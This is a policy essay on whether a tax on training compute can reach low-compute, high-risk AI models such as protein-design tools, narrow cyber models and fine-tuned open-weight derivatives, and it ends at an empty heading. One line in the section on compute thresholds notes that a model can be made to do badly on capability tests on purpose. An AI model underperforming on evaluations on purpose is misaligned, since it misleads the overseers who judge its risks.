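# Low-compute, high-risk AI models and the limits of a training-compute tax

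## What a training-compute tax charges and which models it barely touches

A training-compute tax is a proposed tax on the computation used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers would owe more for training runs that use more computation. People who favour the tax for safety reasons assume that more computation makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm. This is a reasonable rough rule for the largest general-purpose models, but it works badly for models that design proteins, models that do one narrow job in a cyberattack, and altered copies of models that anyone can download. Some of these might help a person cause serious harm, yet they take so little computation to produce that their developers would owe almost nothing.

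### What the tax measures

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on its training data. Each adjustment consists of additions and multiplications, which are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

The standard estimate of training compute for the type of model behind chatbots is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. (A token is a fragment of a word or, in biology, usually one letter of a sequence.) Each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out the correction. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, has 100 billion parameters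 and was trained on one trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey of nearly a hundred such models by Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, gives the same estimate.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies the vocabulary of public finance to AI. The tax base is the quantity on which the government calculates the tax, here FLOP. The rate is the charge per unit of the base. The taxpayer is whoever the law makes liable, presumably the developer, though another company, such as a cloud provider that rents out the chips, could pay the government on the developer's behalf. An excise is a tax on one good, input or activity, such as tobacco or gambling, so a charge per training FLOP would be an excise.

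An excise can also be a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. He argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when the price of an activity leaves out the costs it imposes on outsiders, and that a tax can add those costs to the price. The rate of such a tax should equal the marginal external cost, which is the harm to others from one more unit of the activity. Because the harm from AI is mostly a matter of chance, the relevant figure is the expected external cost, or the probability of harm to others multiplied by the size of that harm in money.

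Faivre and Cen give reasons for taxing AI besides correcting harm, such as redistributing gains and paying for oversight. The right tax base depends on the purpose. If the aim is to fund a regulator, the base only has to identify the activity that creates the need for regulation, and they name frontier training compute as a possible example. Such a tax could achieve its aim even if a protein laboratory paid nothing. A corrective tax, however, can't do its job wherever its base doesn't track the harm.

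They like taxes partly because firms already file returns, governments already audit them, and the US Congress can pass tax law by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. But they concede that a tax lets any developer who can pay it carry on as before, which is a poor result where the harm is irreversible.

### Why anyone would tax compute

Harm is an unworkable tax base because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of catastrophic AI risks as inherently speculative. A tax authority could, however, count compute. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) report in *Position* that the large cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it is for training or inference (running a finished model). They prefer a tax on tokens because they are concerned about losses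 of jobs and tax revenue, but they grant that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit.

A developer also knows in advance roughly how much compute training will use, because model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) are design decisions. This advance knowledge matters because a corrective tax can only change behaviour if the taxpayer can still choose to use less compute. A training-compute tax also suits harms that begin with the model's existence, since a charge on each use would come too late once a dangerous model is in circulation.

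More training compute also generally makes models of the same type more capable, including in biology. Epoch AI reports that xTrimoPGLM-100B beats smaller protein models such as Meta's ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks. Irwin and colleagues note that both the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) use training compute as a proxy for capability and risk.

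Those laws use compute as a threshold, though, and the argument for a threshold only partly applies to a tax. A reporting threshold works if most of the worrying models lie above it, regardless of how much worse one model is than another. A tax with a flat rate per FLOP charges the right amount only if expected harm rises in proportion to compute, over the whole range and across every kind of model. That is a far stronger assumption, and the evidence that bigger language models are more capable does little to support it.

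The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, contrasts compute with carbon. A ton of carbon does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, but a FLOP at a frontier laboratory is not interchangeable with a FLOP at a startup.

Efficiency gains further weaken the link between tax and risk. Irwin and colleagues imagine a company that halves the operations needed to produce the same thousand tokens, which also halves its FLOP tax. Their example concerns inference, but the same logic applies to training. A developer who reaches last year's capability with half the compute would owe half the tax on a model that is no safer.

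Some economists would reject compute as a tax base. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else, and that a standard result in tax theory is an argument against taxing inputs, because the tax raises the cost of everything made with them. He adds that training runs can move abroad. The objection to taxing inputs is strongest against a tax meant to raise money. The case for a corrective tax depends on whether compute really harms outsiders, and Albrecht is suspicious of claims either way. He thinks it plausible that compute benefits outsiders on balance, in which case the right correction would be a subsidy.

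### A proposal without a bill

American politicians proposed many AI taxes in 2026, but the prominent ones tax something other than training compute. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in shares. Virginia approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use, apparently the first of its kind in the country, according to Faivre and Cen. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists chips, cloud computing, data, tokens and robotaxis among the possible targets, but none of its 34 entries is a tax on training compute.

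Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, from September 2026, is less like a training-compute tax than it looks. Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the American debate, describes three new taxes, on digital advertising revenue, on the use of data and on the excess profits of AI companies. The bill puts a price on "computational processing", but as Leahey (2026) noted, it defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data, a volume of data that has no fixed relation to FLOP.

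Senator Ron Wyden's later draft would place an excise tax on the gross receipts of data center services, according to the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). A developer who rents chips might pay a higher rental price as a result, but the tax would still be on receipts. The rate has not been fixed, though the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* gives it as a "low single-digit" percentage.

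The closest thing to a detailed proposal for a training-compute tax is probably felipecalerof's scheme, which would tax all the compute a company uses for research and development. The tax would apply only above a threshold, at a rate that rises with the total. The scheme would also impose a hard cap, with a separate cap on the size of any single training run. It covers more than final training runs because they make up only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate from one laboratory in one year. If that figure is typical, a tax on the final run alone would leave most of a large developer's experiments untaxed.

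### Three kinds of model that slip under

Biological AI models learn mainly from the sequences or structures of biological molecules, and either predict their properties or design new ones. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a large example, shows promise at generating new proteins with valid structures, yet it took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI had released three years earlier. A flat compute tax would charge about the same for both. How dangerous biological models are is disputed, but the compute that would determine their tax is a poor measure of that danger.

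Narrow cyber models do one task that is useful to an attacker. An early example, though not an especially dangerous one, is PassGAN, a small neural network from 2017 that learned to guess passwords by training on leaked ones. Such a model is useful to an intruder because of its training data and single purpose, and neither necessarily increases the FLOP count.

The last kind is the derivative model, which someone makes by further training, merging, compressing or imitating an existing one. Derivatives are easiest to make from open weights, which are parameters a developer has published so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Llama-molinst-protein-7b, for example, is a version of LLaMA-7b, a small language model from Meta, further trained on instructions about protein structure and function. If the tax applies to each training run separately, its makers owe tax only on the extra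 training, however much capability the model inherits. If the tax applies to a model's whole training history, it taxes the same compute again with every derivative. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that fine-tunes (trains a finished model a little further) should count as a developer, and worry that a tax on any form of training would discourage useful adaptation.

### What an invented rate would collect

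At a hypothetical rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, the tax would be $500 million on a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $600,000 on a biological model of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and $10,000 on a model of 10²² FLOP. The table applies this rate to these hypothetical sizes and to real models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates. The last column shows the tax if the first 10²⁵ FLOP of every run were exempt.

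| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tax at $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Tax with the first 10²⁵ FLOP free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run (hypothetical) | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $490 million |
| Mid-sized general model (hypothetical) | 10²⁵ | $10 million | $0 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | about 6 × 10²³ | about $600,000 | $0 |
| Galactica-120B (scientific text, some biological data) | over 10²³ | over $100,000 | $0 |
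| ESM2-15B (proteins) | 10²² or more | $10,000 or more | $0 |
| Nucleotide Transformer (DNA) | 10²² or more | $10,000 or more | $0 |

The small bills are low in dollars but not in relation to what the developers spend on compute. If one operation costs c dollars and the tax on it is t dollars, a run of C operations costs c × C and owes t × C, so the tax is t/c of the compute cost whatever the size of the run. This share can be roughly estimated for xTrimoPGLM-100B, whose developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. That is about three million chip-hours if every chip ran throughout, so a tax of $600,000 comes to 20 cents per chip-hour. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the compute cost $6 million, and the tax adds 10% to that cost.

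The percentage depends on what the developer pays per operation, regardless of how dangerous the model is. Every other model in the table would face the same 10% if its developer paid the same price. A frontier developer with newer chips probably pays less, so its percentage would be higher.

Suppose the harm is a catastrophe that would cost outsiders $1 trillion (again an invented figure). The frontier model's $500 million bill is then the right corrective tax if the model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. The protein model's $600,000 bill is right if its chance is about 1 in 1.7 million, and the smallest models' $10,000 bill is right if their chance is 1 in 100 million. These implied odds come from the FLOP counts, not from a study of what the models can do. If the protein model also had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, its correct tax would be $500 million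 too, more than eighty times what its compute cost on the same assumptions.

### What a threshold changes

Most designs would probably exempt small training runs. A natural threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the European AI Act. That would exempt every biological model in the table, as the last column shows, with little loss of revenue. Without the threshold, the tax on a dozen models of 10²³ FLOP each would total $1.2 million, about a quarter of one percent of the tax on a single frontier run.

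The design of the threshold matters more to developers near it. If the tax applies only to FLOP above 10²⁵, the bill rises gradually from zero. If crossing the threshold makes the whole run taxable, one extra operation adds $10 million to the bill, which gives developers a strong incentive to stop just below the threshold or split the work. Faivre and Cen call size thresholds brittle for this reason.

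A lower threshold for biological models would not solve the problem either. The Biden order set one, requiring developers to report general models above 10²⁶ FLOP and models trained primarily on biological sequences above 10²³. Lowering a reporting threshold makes the full reporting duty apply to more models, but lowering a tax threshold would charge those models only a small amount. If the first 10²³ FLOP were untaxed, xTrimoPGLM-100B would owe $500,000.

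Growth in training compute could eventually narrow the gap. Epoch AI found that the training compute of biological models rose eight- to tenfold a year over the six years before its survey, which covers models up to 2023. A model with about seventeen times the compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B would reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But smaller models would remain available, because the vast majority of those in the survey have weights that anyone can download for free.

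Taxing excess profits instead of compute would not help much with these models either, since a university group that gives its protein model away has no excess profit to tax. Faivre and Cen suggest excess-profit taxes for what they call large-model risks, including biological ones, because such taxes reach the firms that gain most from scale.

### Four views of the gap

One view accepts that the tax covers only the largest training runs and leaves small models, even dangerous ones, for others to deal with. A second view keeps compute as the base but multiplies the rate for models in dangerous domains or with dangerous training data. A third would charge developers when they release a model, so that a developer who publishes open weights pays for the harm that later copies might do. The remaining view is that no tax fits small, dangerous models, and that governments should use other instruments,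 such as safety testing, limits on access or legal liability.

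## The case for taxing only the largest training runs

A government could choose to tax only the largest training runs while accepting that the developer of a dangerous protein model might owe nothing. The best arguments for this choice come from work on compute thresholds for reporting and testing. The leading papers on thresholds don't propose a tax, so anyone who uses their arguments to support one has to check that they still apply.

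### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of thresholds. It calls training compute the most suitable metric currently available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. Compute is easy to count and known in advance, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. It is also hard to game, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A developer can, by contrast, deliberately make a model do badly on a capability test.

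Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million and a run of 10²⁵ about $7 million, assuming a chip rental price they admit is optimistic. A high threshold therefore spares startups and university groups without anyone having to define "small developer".

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and they accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous. Compute predicts a model's loss (its error on test data), loss predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict risk, but each link is loose. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They rate eleven possible metrics, and compute gets only "medium" for its correlation with risk, but it is the only one rated "high" for all three of ease of measurement, resistance to circumvention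 and external verification. They want the threshold to serve as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the law requires.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, takes much the same position. In its article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe a threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. They concede that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, that the industry has no standard way of measuring compute, and that biological design tools trained on little compute might help someone create pathogens worse than any seen so far. Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.

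### Why new dangers tend to appear at the top

A filter that covers only the largest models makes more sense if those models become dangerous before others do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives a reason to expect this, based on a conceptual model rather than measurements.

In the model, a dollar buys a certain number of operations, and those operations produce a certain level of performance. Over time, better chips increase the number of operations a dollar buys, and better algorithms increase the performance that a given number of operations produces. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

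Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the largest spenders also reach higher performance.

Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency doubles every year and that a dangerous capability, X, costs $100 million to reach today. A company that spends $100 million per run has X now. A firm that spends $10 million per run gets it in a little over three years, and a research group that spends $100,000 gets it in about ten. (In general, an actor who spends s dollars per run can reach a capability that costs x dollars today in log₂(x/s) years.) By the time the research group has X, the big company's $100 million buys performance that would have cost about $100 billion at the start. If a more dangerous capability,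 Y, lies between X and that level of performance, the big company reaches it first.

The argument assumes that everyone's budget stays constant, that everyone shares the efficiency gains, and that people use only the models they train themselves. The argument is stronger without the first two assumptions, because the largest spenders have increased their budgets faster than others and can keep their discoveries secret. It is weaker without the third, because a developer who publishes a model's weights gives its capabilities to everyone at once, regardless of their budget.

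Performance ceilings are another problem. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for a bigger budget to improve them. If a harmful capability levels off in the same way, the leaders will stop gaining while everyone else catches up. Better models may not provide enough defence either. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

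They also acknowledge that some dangerous capabilities never needed much compute. They cite an estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. At the hypothetical rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, its tax would have been $100. They still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, and they name hacking as a likely example.

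Developers' reports from 2026 fit that expectation for hacking. In February, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* described the company's first launch of a model it treated as "High" in cyber capability, a classification it made as a precaution. Seven months later, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the higher "Critical" level. The evidence for biology is less clear. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June, warned that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

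This is decent evidence that the largest spenders keep encountering new dangers, but weaker evidence that they encounter them first. OpenAI's designation compares Astra with OpenAI's other models. To rule out that a small specialised model posed the same danger earlier, somebody would have to run the same tests on such models.

### The argument for a narrow tax

If new dangers mostly appear in a few very expensive training runs, a tax on those runs covers them early, and the tax authority needs to know only how much compute each run used. The tax doesn't have to deal with every other risk from AI to be worth having, just as a tobacco duty doesn't have to reduce drunk driving to be worth keeping.

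Heim and Koessler supply a further argument, although they were not writing about taxes. They hold that a crude metric should trigger only cheap and provisional obligations, and that stricter obligations call for higher thresholds. They make an exception where the threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies, such as a rule that large cloud providers must verify who their customers are. A tax of several hundred million dollars is not cheap, so it would have to fit that exception. It could if it applied only to a handful of enormous runs, but not if it also covered university protein laboratories.

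A narrow tax also relies less on compute as a proxy for harm. A flat rate requires harm to be proportional to compute, which is easier to believe of a few large general-purpose models than of a group that includes both chatbots and protein models. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools at all, because data quality matters much more to what these tools can do and because there is little research on how they improve with compute.

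Extending the tax to smaller training runs would also bring in many more taxpayers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, only two models had exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had done so by about mid-2024. Many biological tools are smaller still, needing roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. The government would have to find all these developers and decide which of their models were dangerous, and it would raise very little revenue from them. It would do better to tax only the largest training runs and spend some of the proceeds on a regulator that examines small models too.

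A tax meant for the largest runs needs a threshold that moves. The compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover runs that were no longer exceptional. They mention the option of automatically setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run so far. If that run were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the first 5 × 10²⁵ would be untaxed and the run would owe $450 million at the invented rate. However, whenever one company trained a record-breaking model, all its competitors would get a bigger exemption.

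A moving threshold also means that the tax would fall mainly on the first company to develop a dangerous capability. As efficiency improves, other developers can reach the same capability with smaller runs while the threshold keeps rising, so most of them would not pay the tax.

### What a bill leaves undone

This gap would matter less if the tax led to an inspection, as a threshold does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds identify models for scrutiny. Capability thresholds specify what a model must be able to do before the developer has to add safeguards. Risk thresholds limit the probability and severity of harm directly. British nuclear regulators, for instance, treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. All three kinds set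 conditions for going ahead, whereas a developer who pays the tax can go ahead whether or not anyone has tested the model.

If a large model turns out to be harmless, a developer regulated under a compute threshold loses some time and money on tests. Under European law, it can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk and should be exempt from the extra duties. A developer subject to a compute tax would still pay the full amount. A government could offer refunds for safe models, but it would then have to do the testing that a simple compute tax was supposed to avoid.

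A regulatory compute threshold also misses small models that turn out to be dangerous, but it is usually one part of a larger system. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, even if it falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. (A narrow protein model would probably escape this too, because it isn't general-purpose.) Heim and Koessler can accept the misses because they think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A tax has no such fallback, so a model below the threshold is not taxed, and it is not inspected unless another law requires it.

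Even models whose developers pay the tax may go untested. Pilz and colleagues emphasize the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. They want developers to use this time to test their models and report the results to governments, which could then prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The government would learn from a tax return that a large run had taken place, and the law could require the tax authority to pass this on to a safety regulator. That would be useful, but the regulator would not learn from it what the model can do.

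Setting the rate is also hard. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions on their own. A threshold can work despite this, because it only has to separate models that deserve a closer look from those that don't, but a corrective tax requires a dollar figure for expected harm.

The practical advantages of compute therefore carry over well from thresholds to taxes, because compute is still easy to measure and verify, and is concentrated among a few rich companies. But leaving small models out of the tax is justified only if the government also has another way to find and examine them.

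### Would developers switch to smaller models?

A tax that applies only above a threshold makes large runs more expensive relative to small ones. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10¹⁸ operations cost about 70 cents, so a hypothetical tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations would add roughly 140% to the cost of each operation above the threshold. But if final runs account for only a tenth of research compute, as felipecalerof supposes, taxing only those runs would add about 14% to a company's total compute bill. A real tax rate might be far lower.

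Developers could respond to the tax by training smaller, less capable models, which is what a safety tax is meant to achieve. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer can build an equally capable system by using less compute in training and more when the model runs. They also cite the worry that companies will train several models below a threshold and combine their outputs. Faivre and Cen also expect developers to work around size thresholds, but they don't measure the effect.

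Greater efficiency could also backfire. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists a charge on each company's FLOP among possible taxes that would penalise inefficiency. Getting the same capability from less compute serves the paper's goal of sustainability, but it may harm safety, since efficiency spreads capabilities in the model of Pilz and colleagues. If a taxed company publishes a way to train with less compute, every untaxed developer can use it.

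The evidence on a shift towards specialised models is thin. Pistillo and colleagues say that the market may move towards smaller, cheaper and more specialised models, but they cite an October 2023 prediction by Clem Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, that most companies would realise in 2024 that such models made more sense for 99% of uses. Delangue's business stood to benefit from such a shift, and his forecast did not concern taxes. Pilz and colleagues give examples of small models that outperformed GPT-4 in finance, coding assistance and role-playing. They attribute this specialisation to competition, because small companies do better in areas the leaders aren't pursuing. Companies can therefore profit from specialising without a tax, and these examples can't show how much more specialisation a tax would cause.

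The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could provide better evidence. If developers respond strongly to such thresholds, an unusual number of training runs should stop just short of it. Even a clear response wouldn't necessarily mean more dangerous small models. A company that abandons a giant general-purpose run to save tax seems more likely to build models for finance or programming than for designing proteins, although a good programming model may also help a hacker.

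## The case for higher rates on dangerous domains and data

A tax on compute can still charge some developers a higher rate than others. If an operation used to train a virus-design model causes more expected harm than one used to train a chatbot, a corrective tax should charge more for it, much as many countries tax the alcohol in spirits more heavily than the alcohol in beer. If t is the ordinary rate per operation and m is the multiplier for a category, the developer of a model trained with C operations owes m × t × C. The right multiplier is the category's expected harm to outsiders per operation divided by that of ordinary models.

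No government has set such a multiplier for AI. The nearest American precedent is a reporting rule that treated biology as a special case.

### A threshold a thousand times lower

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful models with both ordinary and dangerous uses. Companies would have to report their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³ operations, which is 1,000 times lower.

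The relevant part of the order gives no reason for either number. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the worry that someone could use biological tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a dangerous genetic sequence just enough that it no longer matches the prohibited sequences screeners look for. This explains why biology might need its own threshold, but not why that threshold should be a thousand times lower rather than ten or a million times lower.

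The most likely explanation is that biological models were much smaller than chatbots. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed all of them, while 10²³ caught the largest. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted three publicly known models above the lower threshold: xTrimoPGLM-100B, the protein model ESM3, and Galactica-120B. (Epoch AI thinks the order probably didn't cover Galactica, because most of its training data was not biological.) If size is the explanation, the factor of 1,000 mostly reflects the difference in compute between the two fields, rather than an estimate of how much more dangerous a biological FLOP is.

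President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 orders and memoranda without giving a reason specific to AI, so the revocation is not evidence that the thresholds were badly chosen.

Supporters of a differentiated tax can borrow the order's basic idea, that biology deserves closer attention at smaller sizes, but its factor of 1,000 is too high for a tax multiplier. At the invented rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, xTrimoPGLM-100B would then owe $600 million, more than the $500 million due on a frontier run with over 800 times its compute. Its developers would owe about a hundred times what the compute itself cost, on the rough estimate of $6 million given earlier. The order required much less of them, since a company six times over a reporting threshold files the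 same reports as a company just over it.

### Rates by what the model is for

A multiplier could depend on the domain where people will use the model. The law would list domains such as protein design or hacking and set a rate for each. The developer usually knows the domain before training starts, so a higher rate could influence the decision to train.

But risk varies widely within these fields. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that biological tools differ in risk, and largely leaves aside those that do defensive or analytic work such as quality control. Halstead likewise thinks that most biological tools pose limited risk. A multiplier of 100 on "biology" would tax a model that checks laboratory data at the same rate as one that designs viruses.

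Narrower fields would help with this, but researchers also adapt tools from one field for use in another. Epoch AI notes that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, was adapted to predict which small changes to human proteins disrupt their function. A tax based on a model's original purpose would miss such later uses, but taxing every possible use would put most biological models at the top rate.

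The same difficulty arises with cyber models, since a program that finds software flaws also helps the people who repair them. The Biden order proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train models capable of aiding cyberattacks, but it kept the interim threshold for those reports at 10²⁶ rather than setting a lower one for cyber.

### Rates by what goes into the model

The order's biological threshold depended on a model's training data, and a tax could too. If data quality matters as much to biological models as Heim and Koessler think, training data should be a better indicator of danger than training compute.

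*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), describes ESM3-open, a version of ESM3 whose developers deliberately left out viral proteins and other sequences of potential concern. Its general performance barely suffered, but it was significantly worse than a sister model trained without the filter at predicting viral fitness, roughly how well a virus with a given mutation would thrive. If this result is typical, a high rate on a small amount of dangerous data could lead developers to drop that data with little loss to the model's other abilities.

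"Biological sequence data" is far too broad a category to tax at a higher rate. Epoch AI reports that 97% of the entries in UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria. Only 2% come from viruses, and only some of those viruses are known pathogens. A better-aimed tax would target the kinds of data that biosecurity experts have suggested controlling. Rivera mentions pathogen genomes, toxic proteins and data that link a virus's genome to the severity of the disease it causes.

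The law would also have to say whether the multiplier applies to the whole training run or only to the share spent on dangerous data. Suppose that 2% of the training data for a model of 6 × 10²³ FLOP is viral, and that viral data carries a multiplier of 100. If the multiplier applies to the whole run, the tax is $60 million. If it applies only to the viral share, the tax is $588,000 for the ordinary data and $1.2 million for the viral data, or about $1.8 million in total. Splitting the run avoids having to decide whether a model is "primarily" biological, a word that developers could exploit. But it assumes that the danger is proportional to the viral share, and a model might learn something harmful from only a little viral data.

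Fine-tuning weakens the case for data rates. The developers of Evo, a model trained on the genomes of bacteria and similar organisms, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, animals and plants. Rivera reports that someone fine-tuned Evo on those viruses shortly after its release. Under data rates, the developers would have paid the ordinary rate, and the high rate would have applied only to the fine-tuning, which normally takes far less compute.

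The tax would also fall on medical research. Rivera points out that data which might help someone make a virus more dangerous is also critical for developing vaccines and treatments against it. He worries that restrictions on such data would favour well-funded groups, which can produce their own. A tax would probably have the same effect, because those groups could afford it.

Sammet and Wale worked out a tax on training data for an AI governance hackathon and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the simplest version of their formula, the tax is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes of training data and by a constant, k, that differs by type of data. Small models are exempt. In their example, a language model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion if k were about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte.

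This is nearly a compute tax in other units, because training compute also depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, and a longer text has more tokens and more bytes. The new element is k, which acts as a data multiplier.

Sammet and Wale wanted to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work). They multiplied by the number of parameters partly to spare narrow research in fields such as genomics, so they meant to tax some of the models at issue here lightly. A government could set k high for pathogen data, but this would be close to the opposite of what they intended.

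### Bands drawn by experts

Rivera argues that policymakers should stop using compute to decide which biological models need oversight and look instead at what the models can do. He is concerned about models that can infer from a pathogen's genetic sequence how easily it spreads or how much disease it causes, and models that can generate new viruses able to replicate. A model with such a capability would face extra review. His proposal concerns review and reporting, but a tax could use the same definitions. Experts would examine each model and place it in a hazard band, which would determine its tax rate.

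RAND Europe, a research institute, has already built something like these bands with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. They found 1,131 tools and cut the list to 57 at the forefront of their categories. They assessed each tool on factors including its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a composite score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they warrant case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

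The index improves on a single rate for biology because it separates about a quarter of the leading tools from the half that look fairly harmless. However, it was designed to pick out tools for closer study, and its bands rank tools without giving the dollar amounts a tax would require. For example, if a government charged an extra $6 million for each Red tool, $1 million for each Amber tool and nothing for the rest, the extra tax on the 57 tools would total $93 million. The index could not show whether those amounts were close to the expected harm.

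Timing is also a problem, because a tax can only discourage a model if the developer knows the rate before training it, and RAND assessed tools that already existed. RAND is planning a calculator that would estimate a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developer enters. RAND presents this as a voluntary self-assessment that would not certify a tool as safe. A tax authority could adapt the idea to issue provisional bands, but developers would then have a financial reason to describe their models as harmless.

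Higher rates are also hard to administer because the evidence behind them may have to stay secret. Halstead recommends that governments sort biological tools by reviewing the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities, because testing the tools directly might mean designing a new virus and then making it. He would keep the results from the public, since they could guide people towards the most dangerous tools. RAND also plans to share its detailed assessments only with trusted governments. But a developer with a $6 million tax bill would reasonably want to see the evidence and challenge it, and even a published list of the models taxed at the top rate would help people find dangerous ones.

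### Denmark's pesticide tax

Taxes that vary with hazard are a practical option outside AI. Denmark has had one on pesticides since July 2013. It replaced a tax set as a percentage of price, under which a cheap but harmful product could be taxed less than an expensive, milder one. Each product now has a load score that combines its danger to human health, its toxicity to other living things and its behaviour in the environment, such as how long it lasts and how easily it reaches groundwater. The tax per kilogram rises with the score, and there is also a basic charge on the active ingredient.

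The government aimed to cut the total load by 40% between 2011 and the end of 2015. Farmers stocked up before the tax began, so sales rose beforehand and fell sharply afterwards. Load measured by sales dropped well below its 2011 level, but some of the early drop came from farmers using up what they had stored. Evaluations have generally credited the tax with part of the reduction, largely because farmers switched to products with lower scores.

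This is encouraging for differentiated rates, although Denmark had advantages that an AI tax would lack. Pesticide makers must submit toxicity data before they can sell a product, and officials could use that data to calculate scores. Biological models have few comparable tests. Rivera says that existing measures, such as how well a model's ranking of proteins matches laboratory results, are hard to translate into risk. Stockpiling would also be a bigger problem with AI. A farmer's stockpile of pesticide runs out after a few seasons, but a developer who trains a model just before the tax begins can use and share it indefinitely.

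An even bigger difference is that doubling a protein model's training compute doesn't make it twice as dangerous. Denmark can sensibly multiply each pesticide's score by the number of kilograms because spraying twice as much of the same product creates about twice the load.

### Why one multiplier can't fit two models

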